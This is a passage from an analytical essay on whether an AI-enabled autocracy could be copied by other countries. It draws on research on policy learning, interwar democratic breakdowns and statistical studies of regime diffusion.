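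The most detailed study of governments learning from each other's growth concerns economic policy. *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, 2010) tries to explain why countries switched between state intervention and market orientation, using data on 133 countries from 1950 to 2001. It classes a country as market-oriented if it met five conditions, including moderate tariffs, no state monopoly on major exports and no socialist economy. About 30% of countries qualified in 1950 and almost 80% in 2001.

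In their model, each government starts with beliefs about how fast its economy would grow under either policy. Every year it sees growth and policy everywhere and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving less weight to distant countries. It then chooses market orientation if

$$E[\beta^M_i] - E[\beta^S_i] > K_i,$$

where $\beta^M_i$ and $\beta^S_i$ are country $i$'s average growth rates under markets and under state intervention, and $K_i$ is the political cost of markets there. The estimates imply that governments saw a policy's effects in countries 1,000 kilometres apart as closely related, with a correlation of 0.85. At 5,000 kilometres the correlation was only about 0.5.

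The model correctly predicts almost 97% of policy choices, but this is easy because governments seldom change course, and only about 2% of the observations are switches. The model predicts 77.4% of those switches to within three years. When Buera and colleagues fixed beliefs at their 1950 level and let only political and economic conditions vary, the figure fell to 24.7%. A simpler regression gives a similar result. Each extra percentage point of growth among market-oriented neighbours raises a country's long-run probability of being market-oriented by about five percentage points, while each extra point among interventionist neighbours lowers it by about six.

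Learning may not explain the whole difference between 24.7% and 77.4%. When Buera and colleagues left learning out but let the political cost of markets shift worldwide from year to year, the model predicted 69.9% of the switches. A worldwide change in fashion, or pressure from lenders, could produce such a shift. They object that yearly adjustments describe the trend without explaining it, and to support this they estimated the models on data up to 1990 and forecast the next eleven years. The share of market-oriented countries actually rose by 24.2 percentage points. The learning model predicted a rise of 17.7 points, and the model with yearly adjustments predicted 5.6. The test somewhat favours learning, though, because the rival model had to assume that the worldwide trend stopped in 1990. They also inferred what governments believed from what governments did. Survey answers about markets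 mostly agree with the inferred beliefs, but some of the comparisons rest on as few as eight or ten observations.

The model's explanation for the slow spread of markets is probably its most useful result for understanding contagion. In the 1950s and early 1960s interventionist economies grew faster, which supported what most governments already believed. Market economies later moved ahead, but the median government in the model did not come to prefer markets until 1991. It would have switched in the 1960s if governments had assumed that a policy has the same effect everywhere. Instead they expected effects to vary by country, and a government that expects this learns only from surprises. Until the late 1980s, the countries that prospered under markets were mostly those that everyone had expected to prosper under them, so governments in over a hundred countries discounted their success, as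 the first party did in the gas-field example.

Buera and colleagues also simulated a new Great Depression starting in 2002. Within five years, between 5% and 10% of market-oriented countries switched to state intervention. The same prediction appears in the version published in 2011. Some countries switched even when the slump hit both systems equally hard. Most countries were market-oriented by then, so the slump produced more evidence against markets than against intervention. A common shock can therefore do more damage to the reputation of the more widespread system, even if that system performed no worse. Democracies and autocracies are now almost equal in number, so this effect would be weak for forms of government unless observers paid more attention to one side.

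The study takes political regimes as given, so it supports autocratic contagion only by analogy. The general mechanism probably still applies, because a government unsure which constitution brings growth has the same reasons to look abroad as one unsure about tariffs. But copying a regime should be slower, because a finance minister can restore a tariff next year, while a president who cancels elections may never be able to step down safely. The motives may also differ. Governments in the model weigh growth against a political cost, whereas leaders who want above all to stay in office might copy a regime with mediocre growth if its ruler had survived three protest movements.

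Governments sometimes say openly that they are waiting for results. Buera and colleagues quote Margaret Thatcher's recollection that another country's foreign and finance ministers wanted to know how her attempt to reduce the state's role in Britain would turn out. They told her that "if you succeed others will follow".

### Mental shortcuts

The political scientist Kurt Weyland doubts that people reason like this when deciding whether to follow a foreign regime change. In *Diffusion Dynamics in European and Latin American Democratization* (2009), he rejects rational learning as an explanation for how challenges to regimes spread, and proposes that people short of information rely on mental shortcuts. One, which psychologists call availability, is judging how common or likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Another, representativeness, is treating two situations as alike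 because they look alike on the surface.

Availability can distort the earlier calculation badly. Suppose ten states have tried AI-enabled autocracy, and one has prospered while nine have stagnated. The second party hears only about the success, treats it as the only trial, and raises its probability that the model works to 0.67. If it had counted the failures, it would have given up on the model. By its own figures, and assuming the ten outcomes are independent, exactly one success in ten has a probability of about 39% if the model does not work and about four in a million if it does. Representativeness would instead lead the party to skip the question of whether its own country resembles the foreign one, so it would not lower its estimate from 0.67 to 0.43.

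Weyland's main evidence is a change in how fast challenges to existing rulers spread. In 1848 revolution spread from Paris to Vienna and Berlin within weeks. Political parties had not yet arisen, so ordinary people decided for themselves whether to join. They rashly followed the foreign precedent, often where conditions were hopeless, and most of these challenges achieved little. By the later twentieth century, people took their cues from leaders of parties and other organizations, who had more information and experience and waited for a good moment. Democratization took from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s to spread across Latin America, although news travelled much faster than in 1848 (Weyland 2014, *Theoretical Conclusions and Comparative Perspectives*). It also succeeded far more often.

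Weyland studied challenges from below, whereas the spread of autocracy between autocracies would depend mostly on presidents, generals and party leaders. They more closely resemble the well-informed leaders in his account, which gives some reason to expect slow and selective copying. But those leaders are careful because they have information and experience, and some heads of government have little of either. A president who has replaced experienced ministers with relatives may be as easily impressed by a foreign success as the crowds of 1848 were. Copying based on mental shortcuts is therefore probably most likely in countries where one person already makes most decisions, many of which are autocracies.

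The slow adoption of market policies also limits how far the shortcuts can explain government decisions. In one experiment by Buera and colleagues, policies have the same effect everywhere, and governments turn to markets in the 1960s. A government that ignored differences between countries would have done the same, but most actual governments took decades longer. Governments may be more careful about economic policy, for which they have permanent ministries and plenty of data, than about a sudden chance to seize or keep power, so the two accounts may both be right about different decisions.

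Rash copying should also produce more failures. Gunitsky compares waves of democracy to a stock-market bubble, in which early enthusiasm draws in countries that cannot sustain the new system. He lists mental shortcuts among several causes of the later collapse. In the roundtable, he said the fascist and communist waves did not follow this pattern because foreign armies overthrew the fascist regimes and force kept the communist ones in place. Lascurettes suspected that most of the causes of collapse, including the loss of early hope, would apply to any regime. If he is right, most AI-enabled autocracies created by hasty copying might not last.

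### Slow and sudden successes

If elites learn rationally, a slow success can eventually persuade as many of them as a sudden one. Suppose each good year is 1.25 times as likely if AI-enabled autocracy works as if it does not (another invented figure). A party that starts out giving a 0.2 probability that it works passes 0.5 in the seventh year and reaches 0.7 after the tenth. But this calculation treats each year as separate evidence. If one gas discovery could explain all ten good years, the tenth adds very little evidence to the first, and growth that began with such obvious luck might persuade nobody.

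A sudden success will quickly persuade a rational elite only if it is unlikely to be luck. Bringing a country through a severe depression while similar countries collapse might be enough, but one quarter of spectacular growth would not. The first countries to copy would probably be those that resemble the original in income, administration and natural resources, and copying would probably slow if the early imitators did badly.

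Timing matters much more when elites rely on mental shortcuts. A decade of steady growth has no single moment that draws attention, so many elites could overlook it or regard it as normal. If the same state put down an uprising in two days, or kept its factories open through a crisis that closed everyone else's, imitators might appear within months. They would include countries with little in common with the original, and the failure of some would do less to discourage the rest. A vivid event could have this effect even if outsiders could not tell what the AI systems had contributed.

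Even an elite convinced that an AI-enabled autocracy is worth copying may have to wait for an opportunity. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective (2018)* sorts thirteen waves of democracy partly by whether outside forces dominated or domestic events set the timing of each challenge. In the post-Soviet "colour revolutions", for example, protesters mobilized around disputed elections. A president who admires an AI-enabled autocracy might find an opportunity at the end of a final term. Copying could then be spread over a decade or more even if every leader had been persuaded in the same week, which would make a sudden success look gradual in the records.

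## The interwar dictatorships as a test of copying

Between the two world wars, elites in dozens of countries could watch new kinds of dictatorship in Russia, Italy and Germany, and crises at home gave many of them a chance to copy these regimes. Very few copied them closely, but many democracies fell.

### From Lenin to Hitler

Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 and then won a civil war. Their success was more striking because other Russian Marxists had insisted that the country was not ready for a communist revolution. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Kurt Weyland Distinguishes Between Fascism and Authoritarianism*, Weyland describes radicals from Hungary to Australia and Brazil who decided that if Lenin could win against all odds, so could they. Revolutionaries declared soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria in 1919, and the Spartacus League rose up in Berlin. Every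 attempt eventually failed, usually violently. In Germany, even the Social Democrats, who still talked of revolution, joined forces with the old army to put down the uprisings.

The Italian state responded more weakly. Workers occupied factories and peasants seized land across the north, and landowners and businesses paid for armed squads to fight them. The squads grew into a mass movement under Benito Mussolini, whom the king made prime minister after the March on Rome in October 1922. Adolf Hitler greatly admired him. A week after the march, Hermann Esser, one of the Nazi Party's founders, announced that "Germany's Mussolini is called Adolf Hitler". Hitler's own coup attempt failed in 1923, but President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933, and German democracy was gone about six months later.

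### How many democracies fell, and what replaced them

According to *Getting Mad or Going Mad?*, 26 of Europe's 28 states were parliamentary democracies in 1920, and 13 of those 26 had become dictatorships by 1938. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, identified 44 separate periods of democracy worldwide between 1918 and 1939, using a definition that requires only genuine competition for votes. Of these, 27 ended before 1939, including at least 11 of the 14 in Latin America.

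*Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years* (Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning, 2015) dates 24 breakdowns of democracy in 21 countries, including two each in Bulgaria, Chile and Romania.

| Years | Europe | Latin America | Japan | Of these, fascist takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–28 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Italy (1922) |
| 1929–32 | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 1933–36 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Germany (1933) |

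No democracy on the list became a communist dictatorship, and only two became fascist. Docupedia, a German reference work on contemporary history, also states that no other fascist movement set up a regime on its own.

Most of the remaining 22 breakdowns led to what Weyland calls conservative authoritarianism. In his definition, fascists mobilize the population and use mass violence to transform society. Conservative dictators want people to stay out of politics while an established elite governs, and their police and army repress only those who actively object.

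Some of the 22 owed little to any foreign example. Aleksandar Stamboliyski, an agrarian leader, won Bulgaria's free election of 1919 and then manipulated the next one. In 1920 Romania's king dismissed an elected government after four months, and from then on he appointed prime ministers who arranged their own election victories. After he switched his support to the National Liberals, they went from 17 seats to 260 in the 1922 election.

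### The double deterrent effect

*Assault on Democracy* (Weyland 2021) argues that fear did more than admiration to end interwar democracy. Lenin's victory inspired fairly small groups of radicals to imitate him, but it frightened much larger and better-armed groups, from generals to moderate socialists. Even after these groups had crushed the imitators, many people doubted that a liberal democracy could keep communism out. Their doubts strengthened the right and helped fascist movements grow. The fascists' extremism and violence then frightened conservatives in turn. The book's conclusion (Weyland 2021) calls this a "double deterrent effect". It explains why communism and fascism rarely spread, and why conservatives who feared both overthrew so many democracies.

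Conservatives feared fascists, even though both were nationalists who hated communism, because fascists wanted to push the established elite aside and many of their leaders came from the lower middle class. Hitler's rise showed how serious the danger was. German conservatives had helped him into office in a coalition cabinet where Nazis held only two posts. They expected to control him, but he outmanoeuvred them within weeks. In the purge of 1934, he had General Kurt von Schleicher, his predecessor as chancellor, killed.

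*Conservative–Fascist Relations and the Autocratic Reverse Wave* (Weyland, 2021) describes two routes to conservative dictatorship. In Spain, Portugal and Brazil, conservatives were strong enough to use fascists as junior partners. In Brazil, Getúlio Vargas hinted to the large Integralist movement that it would have an important role in his dictatorship, then dropped it once he was secure and crushed its small rebellion. In Austria, Estonia and Romania, fascist movements were growing so fast that conservative leaders staged self-coups, seizing full powers while already in office, and then repressed the fascists.

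Germany followed neither route. Weyland (2021) argues in *The German Exception* that its conservatives were strong enough to undermine democracy but too weak to impose their own dictatorship. Franz von Papen, chancellor in 1932, wanted one, but German society was too modern and politically active for an elite to force people out of politics. Germany became the only country to fully copy Italian fascism, after its elites had failed to install a milder regime.

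Fear may not have been the real motive everywhere, since a leader who wants to abolish elections has good reason to exaggerate a threat. Weyland himself says keeping the fascists out was partly a pretext. Estonia is probably the most convincing case of real fear. The far-right League of Freedom Fighters did surprisingly well in elections in 1933 and 1934, just before the conservative Konstantin Päts seized power. The Social Democrats supported him even though his coup suppressed democratic rights, which would be hard to explain if nobody took the League seriously. But fear of fascism cannot explain the 1920 breakdowns in Bulgaria and Romania, because Mussolini had not yet taken power.

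Conservative dictators also borrowed from the fascist movements they kept out of power. *Working across bounded entities* calls one such mixture "fascism-minus-revolution", a formula that could appeal to many more people than those who admired fascism itself. *The transnational co-production of interwar 'fascism'* likewise treats fascism as a set of ideas and practices that people adapted locally, with very different results. Weyland's claim that fascism rarely spread therefore holds for whole regimes but less well for their individual features, which elites could borrow selectively.

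### Slump, prestige and pressure

The most obvious rival explanation to copying is the Great Depression, which hit many countries at once. Møller and colleagues tested its effect on 37 periods of democracy in 33 countries, 18 of which ended in breakdown. They controlled for income, democratic experience, strong landowners and several other factors. The previous year's growth made no clear difference, but each percentage point of lower average growth over the previous three years raised the risk of breakdown by 11.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 20.9%). On that estimate, a five-point drop in average growth would raise the risk by about 73%.

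The slump still leaves a lot unexplained. Nine of the 24 breakdowns came before 1929, and the Netherlands, Belgium and Czechoslovakia suffered almost as badly as Germany and Austria without losing their democracies to it. Cornell and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, concluded two years later that economic crisis in itself was not an important cause. Breakdowns were most frequent from 1933 to 1936, which fits both a delayed effect of the slump and contagion from Germany. Møller and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which weakens their test because the breakdowns may not have been independent of each other.

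The slump could also have undermined democracies by changing which systems looked successful, as the theory of hegemonic shocks predicts. In the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, Lascurettes quotes Gunitsky as saying that people "instantly associated" the Depression with the faults of the American system. Meanwhile Germany recovered, and the Soviet Union promoted its planned economy with some success among Western intellectuals. But other countries did not faithfully copy either system. Nine other democracies fell between 1933 and 1936, when Germany looked most impressive, and by Weyland's classification none became fascist or communist.

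The example of Italy and Germany seems to have mattered more than pressure from great powers. In *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe*, Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup (2016) looked for evidence of both in Poland, Austria and Denmark, and more briefly in the rest of Europe. They looked for leaders who copied Italy's or Germany's methods or cited these countries when they acted, and for arms, money or threats from abroad. Example was much more common than pressure. The main exceptions were Austria and the Spanish Civil War, in which German and Italian military aid helped Franco to win. The democratic great powers did almost nothing to protect democracy in smaller countries, and Britain quickly supported the leader of Poland's coup because it hoped he would make the country stable enough to resist the Soviet Union.

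### Poland, Austria and Denmark

That leader was Marshal Józef Piłsudski, who marched on Warsaw in May 1926. Poland was poor and ethnically divided, with powerful landowners and no parliamentary tradition, and its governments had changed constantly since 1919. Piłsudski did not believe in fascism and avoided comparisons with it. But he had noticed that Mussolini took Rome against much stronger government forces, and he expected to win in the same way, through moral authority. Once in power, he kept parliament and relied on rigged elections. Copying went further in 1937, when his supporters founded a National Unity movement deliberately modelled on the parties of fascist countries.

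Austria was richer and had few ethnic divisions, but it also had influential landowners, and before 1918 its governments had never answered to parliament. Its democracy survived riots in 1927, in which police and militiamen killed 84 protesters, but not Hitler's rise. In March 1933 the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, closed parliament, and he later formed a political front along Italian fascist lines. He regularly asked for advice from Mussolini, who had been arming a right-wing Austrian militia since 1928 and wanted the Social Democrats suppressed. Dollfuss destroyed their party in February 1934, in fighting that killed almost 1,000 people. Austrian Nazis murdered him that July.

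Weyland counts Austria as a self-coup against fascism, which is true with regard to the Nazis. But Dollfuss was also partly copying Mussolini and partly responding to pressure from him, since Mussolini was paying and pushing the Austrian right to follow his example.

Denmark had advantages that Poland lacked, including a prosperous economy, no powerful landlord class and governments that had answered to parliament since 1901. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of its four main parties agreed on a large package of economic and social measures. The German example attracted some Danes. The Conservative Party's youth wing started wearing Nazi-inspired uniforms, but the party's leader fought the trend and had installed more moderate youth leaders by 1936. Parliament banned political uniforms. The Danish Nazi party won 1.9% of the vote in 1939 and only 2.1% in 1943, under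 German occupation. In the Netherlands, Hitler's takeover even reduced support for the small fascist party.

Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup conclude that foreign examples increase political conflict everywhere but bring down only democracies that are already weak. Three countries are too few to establish this, especially since Denmark differed from the other two in so many ways. Cornell and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a comparison of 27 European countries and former British settler colonies. Twelve of them had at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War, and all twelve stayed democratic through the interwar years. Of the other fifteen, only Sweden, Finland and Czechoslovakia stayed democratic, and Czechoslovakia did so only until 1938.

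The older democracies were also richer and had livelier civil societies, so it is hard to say what protected them. Income and democratic experience went together so closely that Møller and colleagues could not separate their effects. Finland's survival as a democracy suggests that political decisions mattered too. Its government passed anticommunist laws in 1930 under pressure from the far-right Lapua Movement, then suppressed the movement and kept holding elections.

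### What a failed model can leave behind

A model can therefore increase the number of autocracies without being copied. Lenin and Mussolini inspired only one full copy that held on to power in these years, but 22 other democracies fell. No one knows how many of the 22 would have survived without the foreign examples, and the number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all. Romania's king would probably have set up his dictatorship anyway, while Estonia and Austria might well have stayed democratic for longer if Hitler had never taken power.

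Suppose a prosperous AI-enabled autocracy inspires a party of admirers in each of ten shaky democracies. In one country the party wins power and builds a copy. In three others the government cancels an election that the party was about to win, and never holds another. The remaining six defeat the party and stay democratic. There are now four more autocracies, but only one resembles the original. The sum of $p_i - q_i$ counts only AI-enabled autocracies, so it would leave out the other three. But if those three governments used AI to hunt for members of the banned party, they might become AI-enabled autocracies too, even though they oppose the original.

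The interwar period gives little support to the third premise of the argument for contagion, that elites elsewhere want the same for themselves, if "the same" means the whole regime. Most conservative elites wanted a system that kept them in power, and both fascism and communism threatened to remove them. The premise has more support if "the same" means parts of the regime, such as Mussolini's method of taking power or his kind of political party.

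The fifth premise is that attempts to copy an autocracy produce autocracies that last. Most of Lenin's imitators lost within months. Some of the conservative dictatorships lasted much longer. Those in Portugal and Spain survived until the 1970s, although Chile and Uruguay returned to democracy in the 1930s. So the copies could fail to last while the dictatorships set up to stop them survived.

Admirers may also scale back their plans if the original fails. Juan Perón spent two years in Italy and admired Mussolini, and Weyland thinks Perón would have liked a fascist regime in Argentina. But by the time he rose to power in 1944, fascism was losing the war. He settled for an authoritarian populism that cracked down on opponents but kept elections. Weyland (2021) argues in *The Edges of the Autocratic Wave* that this milder version then became a model for others in Latin America.

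### Would an AI-enabled autocracy frighten elites?

The hypothetical AI-enabled autocracy lacks most of what made fascism and communism alarming. It has no paramilitaries and no plan to seize estates, and it discourages its citizens from taking part in politics. In Weyland's terms it is closer to conservative dictatorship, the type that did spread. Generals or ministers could adopt it without handing power to a mass movement. The deterrent effect would therefore be weaker, which makes the third premise more plausible than it was for fascism.

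However, the spread of conservative dictatorship is not good evidence that elites would copy a foreign regime. No conservative dictatorship was as prominent a model as fascist Italy or Nazi Germany. Weyland describes the founders of these dictatorships as wanting to preserve what they had or restore something their country had recently lost. They could do either without a foreign model.

Elites might also have a new reason for fear, because a ruler who controls the country through AI may need fewer generals and party officials. Those people could see Schleicher's fate as a warning. A president might then want the system while the army opposed it. If the army staged a coup to stop it, the country could end up with an ordinary military dictatorship that was not copied from another country.

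Without a mass ideology, an AI-enabled autocracy would also probably have few imitators from below. Radicals in Berlin risked their lives for Lenin's model, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing so for administrative improvements such as faster building permits. Frightened governments would then have less reason, or less of an excuse, to suspend elections. *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation* argues that present-day autocrats mainly pursue practical interests and cooperate defensively, and therefore predicts no recession of democracy on the interwar scale. The number of countries now becoming more autocratic makes this prediction look too optimistic, and suggests that democracy can decline widely without a movement comparable to fascism.

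The political scientist Dan Slater doubts that ideology has disappeared. In Democracy Paradox's *Dan Slater Says Authoritarian Ideologies Still Matter* (2026), he agrees that fascism and communism were far more openly ideological than today's autocracies. But he thinks right-wing autocrats share a nostalgia for a pure and uniform nation, while regimes with roots in the Cold War left still tend to monopolize power. Both kinds of ruler could use AI, so AI-enabled autocracy might spread between regimes with different ideologies in a way that fascism could not.

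The size of the first AI-enabled autocracy would probably matter as well. Mussolini's seizure of power influenced coups in Bulgaria, Albania, Greece and Yugoslavia in the 1920s, but the coup leaders mostly learned tactics from it, and fascist ideas played only a minor role. Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup find that anti-democratic examples became much more influential after 1933, when Germany adopted dictatorship and started to recover its strength. An AI-enabled autocracy of thirty million people would more likely have the influence of Mussolini's Italy than that of Hitler's Germany.

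Weyland considers today's democracies much less fragile than those of the 1930s because they face no comparable extremist movements, their people have grown used to liberty, and several have repaired their constitutions. But the protection the old democracies had may not work against every threat. The United States and the United Kingdom both passed the ten-year test in 1914, yet the V-Dem Institute now counts both as autocratizing democracies. Denmark's parties defended themselves against uniformed outsiders. A prime minister who introduced AI-enabled control one administrative reform at a time would be much harder to recognize as a threat.

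## How much regimes catch from other countries

Democracy broke down only about two dozen times between the world wars, each time with a different mix of economic slump, fear and foreign example. That is too few cases to estimate how strongly regimes usually influence each other. Statistical studies of many more countries and years can give a rough estimate, but most were designed to explain the spread of democracy. Some treat declines in democracy as the same process in reverse, which may be wrong.

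### Three estimates of neighbours' influence

A country might gradually become more like its neighbours, whether they are more democratic than it is or less. Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, tested this on countries across the world from 1972 to 1996. They combined Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties into a 13-point index of democracy. For each country and year, they calculated the average gap between its score and those of bordering countries, and checked whether the gap predicted the next change in the country's score.

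Scores stayed the same in 73.5% of the 3,979 yearly observations, so Brinks and Coppedge first estimated how likely a country was to change in a given year, and then how far it moved when it did. Each point of difference between a country and its neighbours was associated with a move of 0.23 points towards them in the model that allowed each country its own normal rate of change, and 0.07 points in the model that allowed only for differences between regions. Both models control for income, presidential government and worldwide trends.

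Brinks and Coppedge translate the larger figure into a change of about one point every four years. This probably overstates the usual pace, because the figure applies only to years in which a country changes. If one of a full democracy's four fully democratic neighbours fell 12 points, from the top of the scale to the bottom, the average gap between the democracy and its neighbours would be three points. If the democracy then changed in about a quarter of years, as the average country did, it would lose roughly 0.5 to 1.4 points over ten years, depending on which estimate is right.

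Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, classed every country as a democracy or an autocracy in each year, instead of scoring it, and estimated the probability that it would switch. Since 1815, a randomly chosen country has had a 75% chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were, and a 14% chance if most were not. Rich countries tend to border other rich countries, so this pattern could arise without any contagion. But the share of democracies within 500 kilometres still helped predict transitions after controlling for income, growth, civil war and the global share of democracies. An autocracy was also more likely to become democratic in a year when a nearby country did.

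In the third study, *The Democratic Domino Theory*, Leeson and Dean (2009) tested a claim that American presidents had made about both communism and democracy, that a change in one country would topple its neighbours like dominoes. They used Polity scores for more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000 and looked at changes over four-year periods. They found that countries catch about 11% of the average change among their neighbours.

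### What 11% means

In simplified form, Leeson and Dean's model is

$$\Delta D_i = \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\,\Delta D_j + \text{other factors},$$

where $\Delta D_i$ is the change in country $i$'s democracy score. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero unless country $j$ borders country $i$. If it does, the weight is one divided by the number of countries that border $i$, so the sum is simply the average change among $i$'s neighbours. The number $\rho$ is the share of this average that country $i$ catches. The model has to estimate all countries together, because influence crosses each border in both directions.

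Suppose a democracy turns into an AI-enabled autocracy and loses 10 points on the 21-point Polity scale. A country next to it has four neighbours, and the other three don't change. That country's neighbours fall by an average of 2.5 points, so it loses 0.11 × 2.5, or about 0.28 points. A country one step further away, also with four neighbours, would lose less than a hundredth of a point.

Leeson and Dean give a similar example in which the United States falls from 10 to 3, Iran's score at the time. Canada, whose only neighbour is the United States, loses 0.77 points, while Mexico, which also borders Guatemala and Belize, loses 0.26. Most countries have several neighbours, which dilutes the influence of any one of them.

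The 0.28-point loss is an average, since Polity scores are whole numbers. It would be the same if one such neighbour in 36 fell by the full 10 points and the rest did not change. If every such fall produced a copy of the new regime, $p_i - q_i$ for each neighbour would be a little under three percentage points. Four neighbours would then produce 0.11 further collapses on average, or 0.12 including the much smaller effects on countries beyond them. It would take about eight collapses to cause one more, so the spread would soon die out.

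Even this may be too high, because the 11% comes from models without year effects or country effects. Year effects remove whatever all countries had in common at a given time, such as a worldwide slump, and country effects remove lasting differences between countries. Adding both usually cuts the estimate by half or more.

| Period | Share caught, without country and year effects | Share caught, with both |
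|---|---|---|
| 1851–2001 | 8–11% | 1–5% |
| 1901–2001 | 11% | 5–12% |
| 1951–2001 | 11–14% | 5–10% |
| 1991–2001 | 10–17% | −2–4% |

Each range covers four versions of the model. They differ in whether they control for a country's earlier score, and in whether all of a neighbour's change can spread or only the part the model cannot otherwise explain.

Other choices also change the estimate. Controlling for income and growth lowers it to 1% for the twentieth century as a whole, but it stays at 10% or more for the later periods. Leaving out islands, which have no land neighbours, raises the estimate for 1951–2001 to about 33% without country and year effects, and to between 12% and 18% with them. At 33%, one collapse would lead to about half a further collapse on average, which is a serious effect but too small to sustain a chain of collapses.

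Leeson and Dean argue that their estimates are safe from reverse causation because no country can choose its neighbours. But a drought or a superpower can push a whole region in the same direction at once. Year effects remove only shocks that hit all countries equally, so some of the estimated contagion may be the effect of shared regional shocks.

### What an average hides

Gleditsch and Ward's results suggest that a country's first neighbour to change has less influence than its fifth, whereas a single rate treats them as equal. A typical autocracy's yearly chance of becoming democratic is well below 1.5% when few of its neighbours are democratic. The chance rises steeply once more than half are, and passes 10% when more than three quarters are. A 10% yearly chance amounts to a 41% chance over five years. Gleditsch and Ward connect this pattern to the economist Thomas Schelling's tipping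 model, in which a small change can set off a cascade once enough others have moved.

If autocracy has tipping points too, the effect of an AI-enabled autocracy would depend heavily on where it arose, and an average across regions would be misleading. Among long-established democracies it might change nothing, but in a region where only a bare majority of countries were democracies, it could lead several countries to become autocracies within a few years.

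The size of a neighbour may matter less than one would expect. Brinks and Coppedge tried giving more weight to neighbours with larger populations, territories or economies, and found no clear improvement. Leeson and Dean weighted by population and got much the same result. This suggests that a state of thirty million people could influence its neighbours about as much as a much larger one could. However, the interwar record suggests that size does matter, since dictatorship became a much more influential example after Germany adopted it. Both findings could hold if large countries matter mainly because people far away notice them, an effect that a comparison of direct neighbours cannot measure.

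Distance may be a poor guide to who copies whom. In *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, Goldring and Greitens studied 199 autocratic regimes between 1961 and 2010 and compared the influence of nearby countries with that of similar regimes, such as other military or single-party governments. Breakdown and democratization spread mainly between similar regimes, and much of the effect of geography disappeared once the model accounted for similarity.

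Goldring and Greitens became interested in the question because of China in 1989. Using Chinese-language sources, they found that the Communist Party worried about Poland and Hungary, which were also single-party communist states, rather than the nearby Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan, where popular movements had recently brought democracy. In February 1989 Premier Li Peng told President Bush that China wanted to avoid labour problems like Poland's.

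An AI-enabled autocracy with a dominant party might therefore appeal most to other dominant parties, including some on other continents. An estimate based on borders would miss nearly all of this copying. However, Goldring and Greitens measured how autocracies fall, and new ones may not spread in the same way. Their result also suggests that if protesters found a way to overthrow one AI-enabled autocracy, its copies could be vulnerable to the same tactics.

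Countries also influence each other through trade, alliances, universities and former colonial ties. *Activists Against Autocrats* (2021) found that democracy, especially freedom of expression and association, also spread through the networks of international campaigning organizations between 1953 and 2013. Countries linked in one way are often linked in several others, so it is nearly impossible to know in advance which link matters. Part of the 11% could therefore come from trade between neighbours, while contagion over all these links together could be larger than 11%.

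### Shocks first, neighbours second

A stronger objection to these estimates, made by Houle and colleagues, is that most studies measure how democratic a country's neighbours are, regardless of when they became so. By this measure, Mexico's democratization in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion from the United States. But the United States had been a democracy for some two centuries by then, so its influence as a democratic neighbour cannot explain why Mexico democratized in that particular year.

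They propose that democratization happens in two steps. An economic shock first brings down an autocracy, because its rulers can no longer pay their supporters and police. Neighbouring regimes then influence whether a democracy or another autocracy replaces it. In this account, democratization comes in waves because economic shocks tend to hit neighbouring countries together. In their data, 8% of autocracies were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbours were, compared with 68% when all were. In Latin America, for example, many governments had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, and higher American interest rates then made their debts unaffordable at about the same time.

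The test by Houle and colleagues covers 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. One equation estimates the probability that an autocracy breaks down in a given year, meaning that its leader loses power irregularly, for instance in a coup, or that it becomes a democracy. A second equation estimates the probability that a regime that broke down was replaced by a democracy. They estimated the two equations together because the regimes that break down are not a random sample of autocracies. In an average year, 7.8% of autocracies broke down, and nearly a quarter of these became democracies.

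Neighbours had no clear effect on whether an autocracy broke down, but economic growth did. An autocracy in a severe contraction had about a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year. Once a regime had fallen, neighbours strongly affected whether a democracy replaced it, while the effect of growth was weak and uncertain. If half of a country's neighbours had become democratic in the previous year, the chance of a democracy replacing the fallen autocracy was about 50%. This effect of recent transitions was brief, and was no longer clear when the model counted transitions over two years.

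Political trouble can cause a slump as well as result from one, so Houle and colleagues needed a cause of slumps that politics could not influence. They used rainfall, because dry years reduce growth in farming economies. Using data on 113 autocracies from 1960 to 2006, they isolated the part of each country's growth that rainfall predicted, and found that low growth of this kind still made breakdown more likely. As before, neighbours affected only what followed a breakdown.

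The method assumes that drought affects regimes only by lowering growth. That is doubtful, because drought can also cause riots by raising food prices, even where the economy is otherwise growing. The method is also less informative about industrial countries. But the main result does not depend on rainfall alone. *Diffusion or Confusion* (2016), the published version of the study, adds international political shocks as a cause of breakdown. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* (Houle and Kayser, 2019) reports the same two steps in data up to 2014.

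Research on protest also casts doubt on the common view that protesters copy successful protests abroad. In *Why Democracy Protests Do Not Diffuse*, Brancati and Lucardi (2019) concluded that countries are generally no more likely to have a democracy protest when a neighbour has recently had one. Brancati had earlier written on the Cambridge University Press blog that protests between 1989 and 2011 were more likely during economic crises. Opposition candidates organized more of them than anyone else, often after losing a close election.

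Bunce and Wolchik (2019), in *Findings in Search of a Controversy and in Need of More Data*, objected that no serious scholar had called this kind of diffusion common. Brancati and Lucardi replied in *What we do not know about the diffusion of democracy protests* that they had wanted to see how well diffusion explains protests in general, and pointed out that many studies and press articles had claimed that protests spread. Both sides could be right if protests rarely cross borders but did so in 1989 and 2011.

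The null result on protests does little to weaken the case that autocracy spreads between countries, because a president who wants to copy a foreign autocracy needs loyal officials and police but doesn't need mass protests.

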